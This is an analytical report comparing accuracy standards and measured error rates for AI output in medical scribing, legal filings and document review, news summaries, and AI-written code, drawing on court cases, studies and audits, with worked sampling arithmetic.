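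Some of these errors involve only a word or two. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe that dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test hadn't found. The amount clinicians edit can't replace an error rate, though many hospitals will be tempted to monitor it because the software can report it automatically. Restoring one word in a 500-word note changes only 0.2% of the text. Drafts may also go unedited because they contain no errors, and physicians at UC Davis left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Monitoring edits could still reveal that a clinician has stopped editing altogether.

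Patients catch some errors that clinicians miss. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, describes a patient who spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. That patient was a healthcare professional, and most patients would find such an error harder to spot. Healthwatch collected only 44 stories about AI scribes from people who chose to share them, and not all were about errors, so the stories can't show how common errors are. Healthwatch wants national standards that cover how staff should check the summaries.

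A hospital could learn much more from its sample by keeping the AI's draft, the signed version and the recording for each selected note. An independent clinician can then check both versions against the recording. Errors in the drafts show how accurate the scribe is, and the share of them that remains in the signed notes shows how much the doctors miss. If the drafts in the sample contain 20 serious errors and 8 remain after signing, the doctors caught about 60%. The audit has to happen before the recordings are deleted. In the Hawaii pilot, the supplier deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days.

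## Accuracy standards in law

Lawyers work to two different accuracy standards. A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for every citation in it, so a low error rate is no defence and checking a sample isn't enough. But when one side in a lawsuit searches a large set of documents for those its opponent has requested, courts accept sampling and expect the search to miss some.

### The duty to check every citation

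This duty is older than AI, and lawyers take it on when they sign a court paper. In New York, anyone who signs one certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its contentions aren't frivolous. Rule 11 of the federal rules imposes a similar duty. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. The court dropped the idea after many commenters argued that the existing rules were enough, as Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

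Other rule-makers have chosen to state the duty explicitly. Florida has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. The Texas proposal also covers quotations and holdings (what a court decided).

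Bar guidance allows spot-checks for some work. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. For anything that goes to a court, it tells lawyers to review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

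### What judges expected lawyers to check

In a New York foreclosure case, a lawyer's five filings cited at least 23 cases that don't exist. At the hearing, the lawyer estimated that 90% of the citations were accurate. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, Fisher (2026) called that "simply unacceptable", and the court fined the lawyer $5,000 for misusing AI.

A higher accuracy rate wouldn't have been a defence either. At 99% accuracy, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations would still contain at least one bad citation. A single invented case can be enough for a sanction, as Bush (2026) wrote for the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*. The lawyers in that case had cited some genuine authorities, but the court gave them no credit for it.

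Checking that a case exists is only the first step. The 2026 decisions show at least four things that judges expect a lawyer to have checked:

| What to check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | *LeTennier*: the citation for an invented New York case led to an Illinois case with a different name |
| Are the quotations real? | *Farris*: three quotations don't appear in the sources cited for them |
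| Does the case support the point? | *Farris*: the brief described a ruling as reversing a longer sentence when it had upheld one |
| Are the facts of the present case right? | *Fletcher*: the brief denied that the other side had served a formal motion, and it had |

The false quotations in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) came from CoCounsel, an AI product sold by the publisher of Westlaw, a major legal database. The lawyer had a staff member use it to produce the first draft, then spent six hours adding to that draft without noticing the false quotations. The court held that lawyers must examine "every citation" and that leaving staff to supervise the AI's work was not enough. By the same reasoning, a lawyer can use an AI citation checker to help find errors but must still examine every citation.

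Sampling would also work badly here. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two are invented. A lawyer who reads ten at random has a 56% chance of missing both, and one who reads 30 still has a 6% chance. At ten minutes each, reading all 40 takes less than seven hours.

Still, a brief doesn't have to be perfect. In *Whiting*, Bush's count of more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements excluded typos and sloppy citations. Judges won't excuse a lawyer for failing to check the cases, but one who has read them all and gets a page number wrong is unlikely to be in trouble.

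Courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach, the law firm Kegler Brown notes. The Sixth Circuit removed Farris's lawyer from the case and refused to pay for the work. In Mississippi, both sides in one dispute filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Some judges now expect lawyers to check the other side's citations too. The ABA Journal reports that a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that one lawyer hadn't.

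### How many cases there are

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. His database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI. Many of the people responsible had no lawyer, and a few were judges. In February 2026, lawyers in the United States accounted for 239 cases.

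The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The fall may be partly an illusion, because some cases take months to reach the database. Charlotin has now logged 944 cases from before 2026, after subtracting the 1,390 for 2026. The total at the end of December 2025 was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he has probably found more than 200 older cases since then. If late finds raise the third-quarter figure by a similar proportion, most or all of the decline could disappear.

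The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The count also depends on how a case is defined. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, kept by a barrister, reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026).

### How accurate legal research tools are

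Legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in Stanford tests from 2024, published in 2025. This is still the most quoted figure, although the companies have changed their products since.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer Stanford study, tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Two were commercial products that survey the law of all 50 states. The third, STARA, is a research system that some of the same team helped build. The reference standard was a survey that government lawyers spend over six months compiling. In this table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and *recall* (also called sensitivity) is the share of the true "yes" answers that it found.

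| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the government survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found most of the laws, but was wrong about half the time when it reported one. Lexis's tool missed 71% of the laws. Omissions are harder to catch than false positives, because a lawyer can check a false positive by reading the statute the tool cites.

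The bottom row shows how far a faulty reference standard can distort a result. Many of STARA's apparent errors were real laws that the government lawyers had overlooked. Afane and colleagues corrected for this only in STARA's score, so the fair comparison with the commercial tools uses its uncorrected 83%. The commercial tools' scores might also rise if they were checked against a corrected survey. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the team had to cut the background that the other tools received.

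AI does much better on ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, tested three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 such questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other and beat the lawyers on accuracy (LawNext, 2025). An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements.

Neither test measured how often a tool invents citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent decline in that rate. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models may do better, but a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

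### Document review: recall, precision and elusion

In US lawsuits, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a case in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages. In another, one company collected 322,524 documents and handed over about 24,000, at a cost of $791,700.

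The lawyer who signs the response certifies that it isn't unreasonable given the needs of the case, the amount of money at stake and the importance of the issues. The standard is reasonable care, as it is for a brief. Reasonable care can include reading 40 cases, but not 80 million pages. A federal judge said in 2014 that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process."

Lawyers judge a document review by its recall and precision, calculated for relevant documents instead of "yes" answers. They also use *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In an *elusion test*, reviewers estimate this share by reading a random sample of the discarded documents.

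Suppose an AI picks 10,000 documents out of 110,000, and people confirm that 8,000 of them are relevant. Precision is 80%. Reviewers then read 1,500 of the 100,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones. Elusion is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%, so the discarded pile holds about 1,000 relevant documents, and

recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 1,000) = 89%

The uncertainty in elusion carries through to recall. The exact 95% interval for 15 in 1,500 is 0.56% to 1.64%:

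| | Elusion | Relevant documents discarded | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 0.56% | about 560 | 93% |
| Best estimate | 1.00% | 1,000 | 89% |
| Top of the interval | 1.64% | about 1,640 | 83% |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the relevant documents in the sample, the pile holds about 1,250 relevant documents and recall is 86%.

An elusion rate means little without the number of relevant documents found. If the AI had found only 500 relevant documents instead of 8,000, the same 1% elusion rate would put recall at 33%. A party that reports that 99% of the documents it discarded were irrelevant may still have missed most of the evidence, because nearly everything in a large collection is irrelevant.

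The result also depends on which discarded documents are tested. Suppose the party had used keywords to remove another 400,000 documents before the AI saw any, and 0.5% of those are relevant. The review then missed 2,000 more relevant documents, and recall falls from 89% to 73%. Testing only the AI's discards wouldn't reveal this. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend drawing one sample from the whole collection when a review combines several methods. In a 2025 lawsuit over insulin prices, the two sides agreed that a validation test was needed but disputed which documents it should cover.

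### How much recall courts accept

Judges have mostly avoided setting a numerical accuracy standard. In litigation against Uber in 2024, the court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to set a percentage. In a case that year about social media and teenagers, the judge ordered each side to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review but didn't specify them.

The recall figures that do exist are usually between 70% and 80%. When a Virginia court first allowed this kind of AI review in 2012, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, the side that wanted to use it had proposed 75%. The most detailed protocol is a 2018 order in a chicken price-fixing case. Under that order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove the review was adequate, since the quantity and nature of the missed documents also matter.

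The chicken order also sets out how to test an AI-assisted review. An expert in the case reads 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 that the AI excluded before anyone read them. The documents are mixed together, and the expert isn't told which group each came from, so the expert can't simply defer to the earlier decision.

By this standard, the review in the example would probably pass, since the low end of its recall range is 83%. But recall doesn't measure how important the missed documents are. If a party misses 17% of the relevant documents, those could all be duplicates and routine emails, or they could include the one message that proves the case. Someone should therefore read the 15 relevant documents from the sample to see whether they add anything new. In one 2023 case, running a single extra search term on the discarded pile was enough to cast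 doubt on an elusion test.

### Validating a review by a language model

Older review software learned from documents that lawyers had already marked, but a language model works from written instructions, which lawyers can test before running them on the whole collection. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, a guide to one widely used product, explains the method as of April 2026. People mark a random sample from the whole collection. The software then compares their marks with the model's and reports recall, precision and elusion, each with an exact 95% interval.

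The model scores each document, and the lawyers choose the cut-off score at which a document counts as relevant. A lower cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The lawyers choose the cut-off after seeing the results, which can make it look slightly better than it is. Testing it on a fresh sample at the end of the review avoids that problem.

The software treats the human marks as correct, though Relativity recommends that lawyers check them. The recall figure also excludes documents that the model couldn't process. If there are 3,000 of those and 8% are relevant, the figure leaves out about 240 relevant documents, and people will have to read all 3,000 to find them.

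A random sample of the whole collection must be larger when relevant documents are rare. Measuring a recall of about 89% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 150 relevant documents. In the example, where 8% of documents are relevant, a random sample of about 1,850 should contain that many. If only 1% were relevant, the sample would need to be about 15,000.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to define, before the review starts, what counts as finished, and to keep a record of the validation. They don't ask for higher recall from language models than from other methods. That seems right, since the opposing party wants the documents however they were found.

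### Why one privileged document can matter more

Some relevant documents are *privileged*, meaning the party may withhold them. The main kind is confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Handing one over by mistake can do far more damage than handing over hundreds of irrelevant documents. Reviewing 300 irrelevant documents at a minute each wastes five hours of the other side's time, but a single memo in which a company's lawyer calls its defence weak could change the settlement amount.

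Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a party that accidentally discloses privileged material in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. A judge can also order in advance that disclosures won't waive the privilege. The other side then has to return the memo, but its lawyers may already have read it.

Suppose the 8,000 documents ready to go out include 40 privileged ones, and a screening step catches 38. The two it misses amount to an error rate of 0.025%, which would be very low by almost any other standard in this field. Sampling is poor at finding them, because a random 1,500 of the 8,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular document. It is better to search for the names of every lawyer involved, have people read everything that turns up, and get the judge's order before sending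 anything.

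## Accuracy standards in journalism

News organisations base their accuracy standards on procedures rather than a maximum error rate, and a low error rate doesn't excuse a false story. Reporters must verify what they write before publication, and editors must correct any errors found later. *Accuracy In Journalism* describes accuracy as central to press councils and codes of ethics. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, quoted by the News Literacy Project, journalists should "acknowledge mistakes and correct them promptly and prominently."

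Publications vary widely in how much they verify. Some magazines, most famously *The New Yorker*, employ fact-checkers who go through a finished article line by line and recheck each claim against documents, notes or phone calls. In daily news, the reporter is mostly responsible for the facts. An editor reads the story for anything that looks wrong, unclear or legally risky, but rarely goes back to the original material.

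Daily newsrooms don't have enough staff to check every claim twice. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. A single answer could take multiple hours to check. At two hours per story, a newsroom publishing 20 stories a day would need five full-time fact-checkers.

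### How often newspapers get it wrong

Researchers have measured the human baseline since the 1930s by sending published stories to the people who appear in them and asking what is wrong. Mitchell Charnley, who pioneered the method, found errors in 46% of stories. The largest study came out in 2005, when Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers. Jonathan Stray, who writes about news accuracy, reproduces Maier's comparison with earlier studies, including these:

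| Study | Stories reviewed | Average errors per story | Stories with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillinghast, 1980 | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Maier, 1999 | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| Maier, 2005 | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the 61% includes subjective errors, which are matters of judgement such as exaggeration or missing context. They put the share of stories with a factual error, such as a wrong name or number, at nearly half. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) describes the whole 61% as factual and concludes that journalists have become less accurate since Charnley's time. That conclusion looks much weaker if only about half of the stories had factual errors.

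Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl later repeated the exercise with five newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy. Sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States. Poynter (2012) notes that the response rate in Italy was very low, so the Italian figure is only exploratory.

Sources are a good reference standard for some errors, such as misspellings of their own names or wrong job titles, but a poor one for others. A mayor may call an accurate quotation wrong because it was embarrassing, or not report a flattering mistake. Sources also can't judge the parts of a story about somebody else. In Maier's 2005 study, sources never returned about a third of the stories. If none of those had contained a factual error, the share of stories with one would fall from 48% to about 33%, which is still high.

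MediaWell's *Measuring Media Accuracy* describes other ways to check the news, including databases of events and fact-checkers' verdicts. A database can confirm the date of a protest but not what a witness told a reporter.

Newspapers correct very few of their factual errors. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) reports that Maier surveyed 22 American newspapers, with 400 sources in each of 20 markets, and found that 98% of factual errors went uncorrected. According to the News Literacy Project, researchers have suggested that this is partly because many people who spot an error never tell the newspaper, and newsrooms often ignore those who do. If only 2% of errors are corrected, ten published corrections would imply about 500 errors. A newsroom therefore can't estimate its error rate, or its AI's, by counting corrections.

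### The broadcasters' study of AI assistants

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each aspect of an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

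| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Any of the problems the journalists looked for | 45% |

The share of answers with a problem rises from 45% to 81% when lesser issues are included. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation. Perplexity, for example, invented two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and altered a third.

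The overall rate of significant issues, 45%, is a poor guide to whether the assistants got the news right. An answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, and had sourcing issues in 72%. Leaving Gemini out would lower the overall rate to about 34%. All four assistants had accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

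The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported, which should have removed some false alarms. They don't describe a similar review of the answers the journalists passed, so errors the journalists missed probably weren't counted. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The published counts allow a rough comparison with newspapers. Leaving out misquotations, 48% of the answers had at least a minor inaccuracy, the same share as for the American newspaper stories. But the journalists could check a whole answer against its sources, while the people in a news story usually knew only their own part of it. Journalists checking the newspaper stories as closely might well have found more errors, so the equal shares don't show that the assistants were as accurate as newspapers.

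### What the 30 questions represent

The questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. The researchers chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and didn't try to trick the assistants. Difficulty still varied a lot between questions. When asked how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup, the assistants gave answers with a significant issue other than sourcing 9% of the time, compared with 48% when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

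Each question produced about 90 answers, so the sample measures performance on those 30 questions much better than performance on news questions in general. If only a twentieth of the variation in results came from differences between questions, the 2,709 answers would predict how the assistants would do on new questions about as precisely as 500 independent answers. The sample also contains few fast-changing stories, because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance. Every question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's work where possible, which most people wouldn't do. The study also provides little evidence about AI that summarises a story for the reporter who wrote it, which is an easier job.

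The assistants seem to have improved. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 six months later. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 6 to 22 percentage points. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

All these figures describe models that are well over a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that it was still using the 2025 results in July 2026. Newer tests measure different things. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard tried false stories spread by China,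 Iran and Russia on several chatbots. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

### Newsrooms that went back and checked

CNET, a technology site, provides the clearest count of errors in published AI-written articles. In early 2023, after readers learned of factual errors in one of them, its editors audited the rest. They corrected 41 of 77 articles, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. That rate is for articles that people had already reviewed. According to CBS News, CNET's editor-in-chief said that editors had outlined the articles, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts before publishing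 them.

She also said that few articles needed substantial correction, and that others had minor problems such as incomplete company names and transposed numbers. But a transposed number isn't always minor in an article about personal finance. The AI Incident Database describes one of the worst errors, a claim that $10,000 deposited at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300.

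Other newsrooms have published less complete figures. Darcy (2025) writes in *Bloomberg and the Bots* that AI summaries on at least three dozen Bloomberg article pages contained factual errors. Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met editorial standards, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both statements could be true, since 36 bad summaries would be 1% of 3,600. But if Bloomberg counted as failures only the summaries it had taken down, the 99% figure does not account for errors that nobody noticed.

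Published corrections do not cover every error that newsrooms fix. At McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, someone removed an erroneous line from an AI-assisted article without publishing a correction. Columbia Journalism Review calls this an apparent breach of company policy. McClatchy said its journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor later found one attribution unclear.

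### Current rules on human review

Many newsrooms require a person to check AI-written text before publication. At *Bergens Tidende*, a Norwegian daily, AI can't write the stories, but it does write short versions of finished ones. The reporter checks each short version, and then an editor does. The paper's development editor guesses that about one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point (Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). The two checks together take at most about four minutes, so checking all 20 stories on a busy day would take no more than 80 minutes. Sampling would save little there. The check is quick because the reporter already knows what the story says. (Trattner runs a research centre that the paper and its owner, Schibsted, help to fund.)

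At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, AI suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day. A second AI model checks the suggestions before journalists see them. In October 2026, this checker rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The share of work an AI judge rejects isn't the true error rate.

Other organisations are less strict, or have rules that are hard to follow in practice. Bloomberg said its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, but staff told Darcy they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. In August 2026, *The New York Times* began testing AI search summaries that no journalist reads before they appear. Its union wants mandatory human review (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk*). According to Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted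 reporter*, one AI-assisted reporter at the business site Quartz was writing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each story.

### Why an average error rate suits news badly

An error rate that counts all mistakes equally gives a misspelt name the same weight as a false accusation. A newsroom that misspells 20 names in 1,000 stories therefore has 20 times the error rate of one whose only mistake in 1,000 stories is to name the wrong man as a murder suspect. The false accusation does more harm, because the man can lose his job before the correction appears, and many people who read the accusation will never see the correction.

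Separate limits for serious errors help, but checking a sample still won't protect a person who is falsely accused. If one of 1,000 stories contains the false accusation, an editor who checks a random 50 has a 95% chance of missing it. Newsrooms have to check every accusation and every quotation. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* published a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI's summary of his views. Someone who compared the words with a recording or transcript would have caught the error, however accurate the AI usually was.

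The EBU and BBC similarly argue that a single error by an AI assistant about health, security or conflict can do a lot of harm, even if errors are rare. They add that news organisations, unlike AI assistants, have robust processes for correcting their mistakes. Maier's results suggest that those processes catch far fewer mistakes than they should, at least at American newspapers twenty years ago.

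### Where sampling fits

Sampling works best for large numbers of similar, low-risk items, such as automated reports on company earnings or minor sports matches. Software can compare every figure with the original data at almost no cost, and people can check a random sample for mistakes in the wording. If an agency publishes 3,000 earnings reports and an editor finds no errors in a random 150, the error rate is probably below 2%.

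Automated reports tend to fail in groups. Suppose the software mishandles stock splits, and 30 of the 3,000 companies have had one. All 30 reports will be wrong, but there is about a one-in-five chance that the sample of 150 includes none of them. It's worth listing the unusual cases, such as stock splits, losses and abandoned matches, and reading two or three reports of each kind. A report can also match its data perfectly and still be wrong because the data is wrong. In 2017, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* published an automated report of an earthquake that had happened in 1925, because the US Geological Survey had sent out a false alert.

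For translations, a bilingual journalist can check a random sample of routine articles to see whether the system is good enough, and read in full any article that could damage somebody's reputation. For transcripts, comparing randomly chosen minutes with the recordings will show whether the software is accurate enough for searching through interviews, but a reporter still has to listen to a passage before quoting it.

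Search summaries like those at *The New York Times* are harder to check, because software writes them when a reader asks and no editor can approve each one in time. The newsroom could still estimate their error rate by regularly checking a random sample of the summaries readers received. It could also stop the tool from answering questions about criminal allegations, where finding an error the next day would be too late.

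## Accuracy standards in software

Programmers can check their work by running it, which nobody can do with a news story or a doctor's note. A computer can repeat thousands of tests on every change, and if an update breaks a website, the team can often restore the old version within minutes. But the harm from one change that exposes every customer's password can outweigh the benefits of thousands of good changes.

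The failure rate people will tolerate also varies widely. Few users notice if an online service fails one request in 1,000, while the systems that fly an airliner should cause a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion hours.

### The usual order of checks

A programmer or an AI agent usually proposes a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits that others can discuss before the project's maintainers *merge* it into the main code. Automatic tests run first, and then a person or another AI may review the change. After the merge, the team can release the change to a small share of users, which engineers call *canarying*, and watch for errors before releasing it to everyone.

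Canarying works well for common faults. But if a fault affects one user in 100,000, a trial release to 10,000 users has a 90% chance of missing it. Restoring the old version also doesn't help if the new one has already leaked private data.

Random sampling is most useful for auditing changes that nobody read before merging. Suppose a company merges 2,000 AI-written changes each month with only automatic checks. Engineers read a random 150 and find no serious faults, so by the rule of three the rate of serious faults is probably below 2%. This assumes they would recognise a fault, and people often miss silent defects in an agent's code. But if three of the 2,000 changes leak customer data, there is a 79% chance that the sample includes none of them. It would be safer to have people read every change that affects logins, payments or personal data before merging it, and to use the audit for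 the rest.

### How much AI-written code people read

AI was generating about half of the new code at Google by early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The best evidence on who reads such code comes from public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories, the online stores that hold each project's code:

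| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By at least one person | 5,350 | 16% |

People may have read more than 16%, because a maintainer can look at a change without leaving a comment.

Review seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. Most of the shift was towards reviewing every agent pull request. The study counts repositories, so a small project counts as much as a large one, and its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.

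In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, maintainers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Human review may have improved the pull requests, but people may also have chosen to review the more promising ones.

### How often the merged code needs fixing

One way to measure defects is to count how many merged changes need a repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests were followed by a possible fix, but only 4.5% by a verified one. Anyone quoting a defect rate from this study therefore has to say whether it counts possible fixes or only verified ones.

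The study compared agents with people over the same period. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Rates for individual agents ranged from 3.2% for Claude Code to 5.5% for OpenAI Codex, but the Claude Code figure comes from only 63 merges. Its Wilson interval is about 1% to 11%, which is too wide to rank the two.

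Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked agent and human code across 182 repositories and found that both received similar amounts of later maintenance. However, more of the maintenance on agent code was corrective, and agents introduced more security weaknesses. Agent code also received more maintenance in projects that skipped review more often, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes, although careless projects might have had more trouble with any code.

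*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reached a different result. It identified repairs by searching change descriptions for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix", then traced each repair back to the change that caused the problem. The rates at which agents and people introduced faults were generally not significantly different, and the agents' rate fell over time. Searching for words is a crude way to find repairs, and the extra noise could easily hide a gap of one or two percentage points. On this evidence, agent code seems likely to contain somewhat more faults than human code, but newer agents may already have closed the gap.

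All these counts leave out faults that nobody has found. They could also exaggerate the difference if maintainers watch AI-written code more closely than their colleagues' code.

### How often it has security flaws

Published rates of security flaws in AI-generated code range from about 12% to 56%, largely because researchers checked different things. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 coding prompts each and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the outputs on average, with rates from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The prompts included tasks where mistakes are especially easy to make, such as memory allocation, and most of the models were older or smaller.

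The lowest rate comes from code in public projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which Schreiber and Tippe found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI. The share of unsafe files could be higher or lower, because some flaws go undetected and a detectable weakness may not be exploitable.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

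Maintainers may reject a code change even if it passes every test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them where each patch came from. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after an adjustment for how strict they were. Some patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

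The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only about 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%. With only 47 patches, the interval for that baseline runs from roughly 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The AI also had only one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer would normally revise it after feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The result is good evidence that tests overstate how much AI code is ready to use, but it is not a good estimate of how much maintainers would reject today.

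Tests can also be too strict. The maintainers found that the benchmark had rejected a valid patch for one of 27 problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works.

The share of pull requests that maintainers reject isn't a defect rate either. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and attributed 17.3% of the rejections to inactivity and only 5.6% to an incorrect fix. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found no explanation for 38.8% of the rejected pull requests it examined. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed without comment most of the pull requests they had marked as AI slop, and closed some because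 the code merely looked AI-written. Maintainers also accept flawed work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that they merged 73.5% of agents' attempts to tidy up existing code, and that many of those introduced new warnings from a code-quality checker.

### Error budgets for online services

Companies that run online services often set a limit on failures rather than on faulty changes. An *error budget* is the amount of failure a service can have before it misses its target. If the target is to be available 99.9% of the time, the budget is the other 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

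| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
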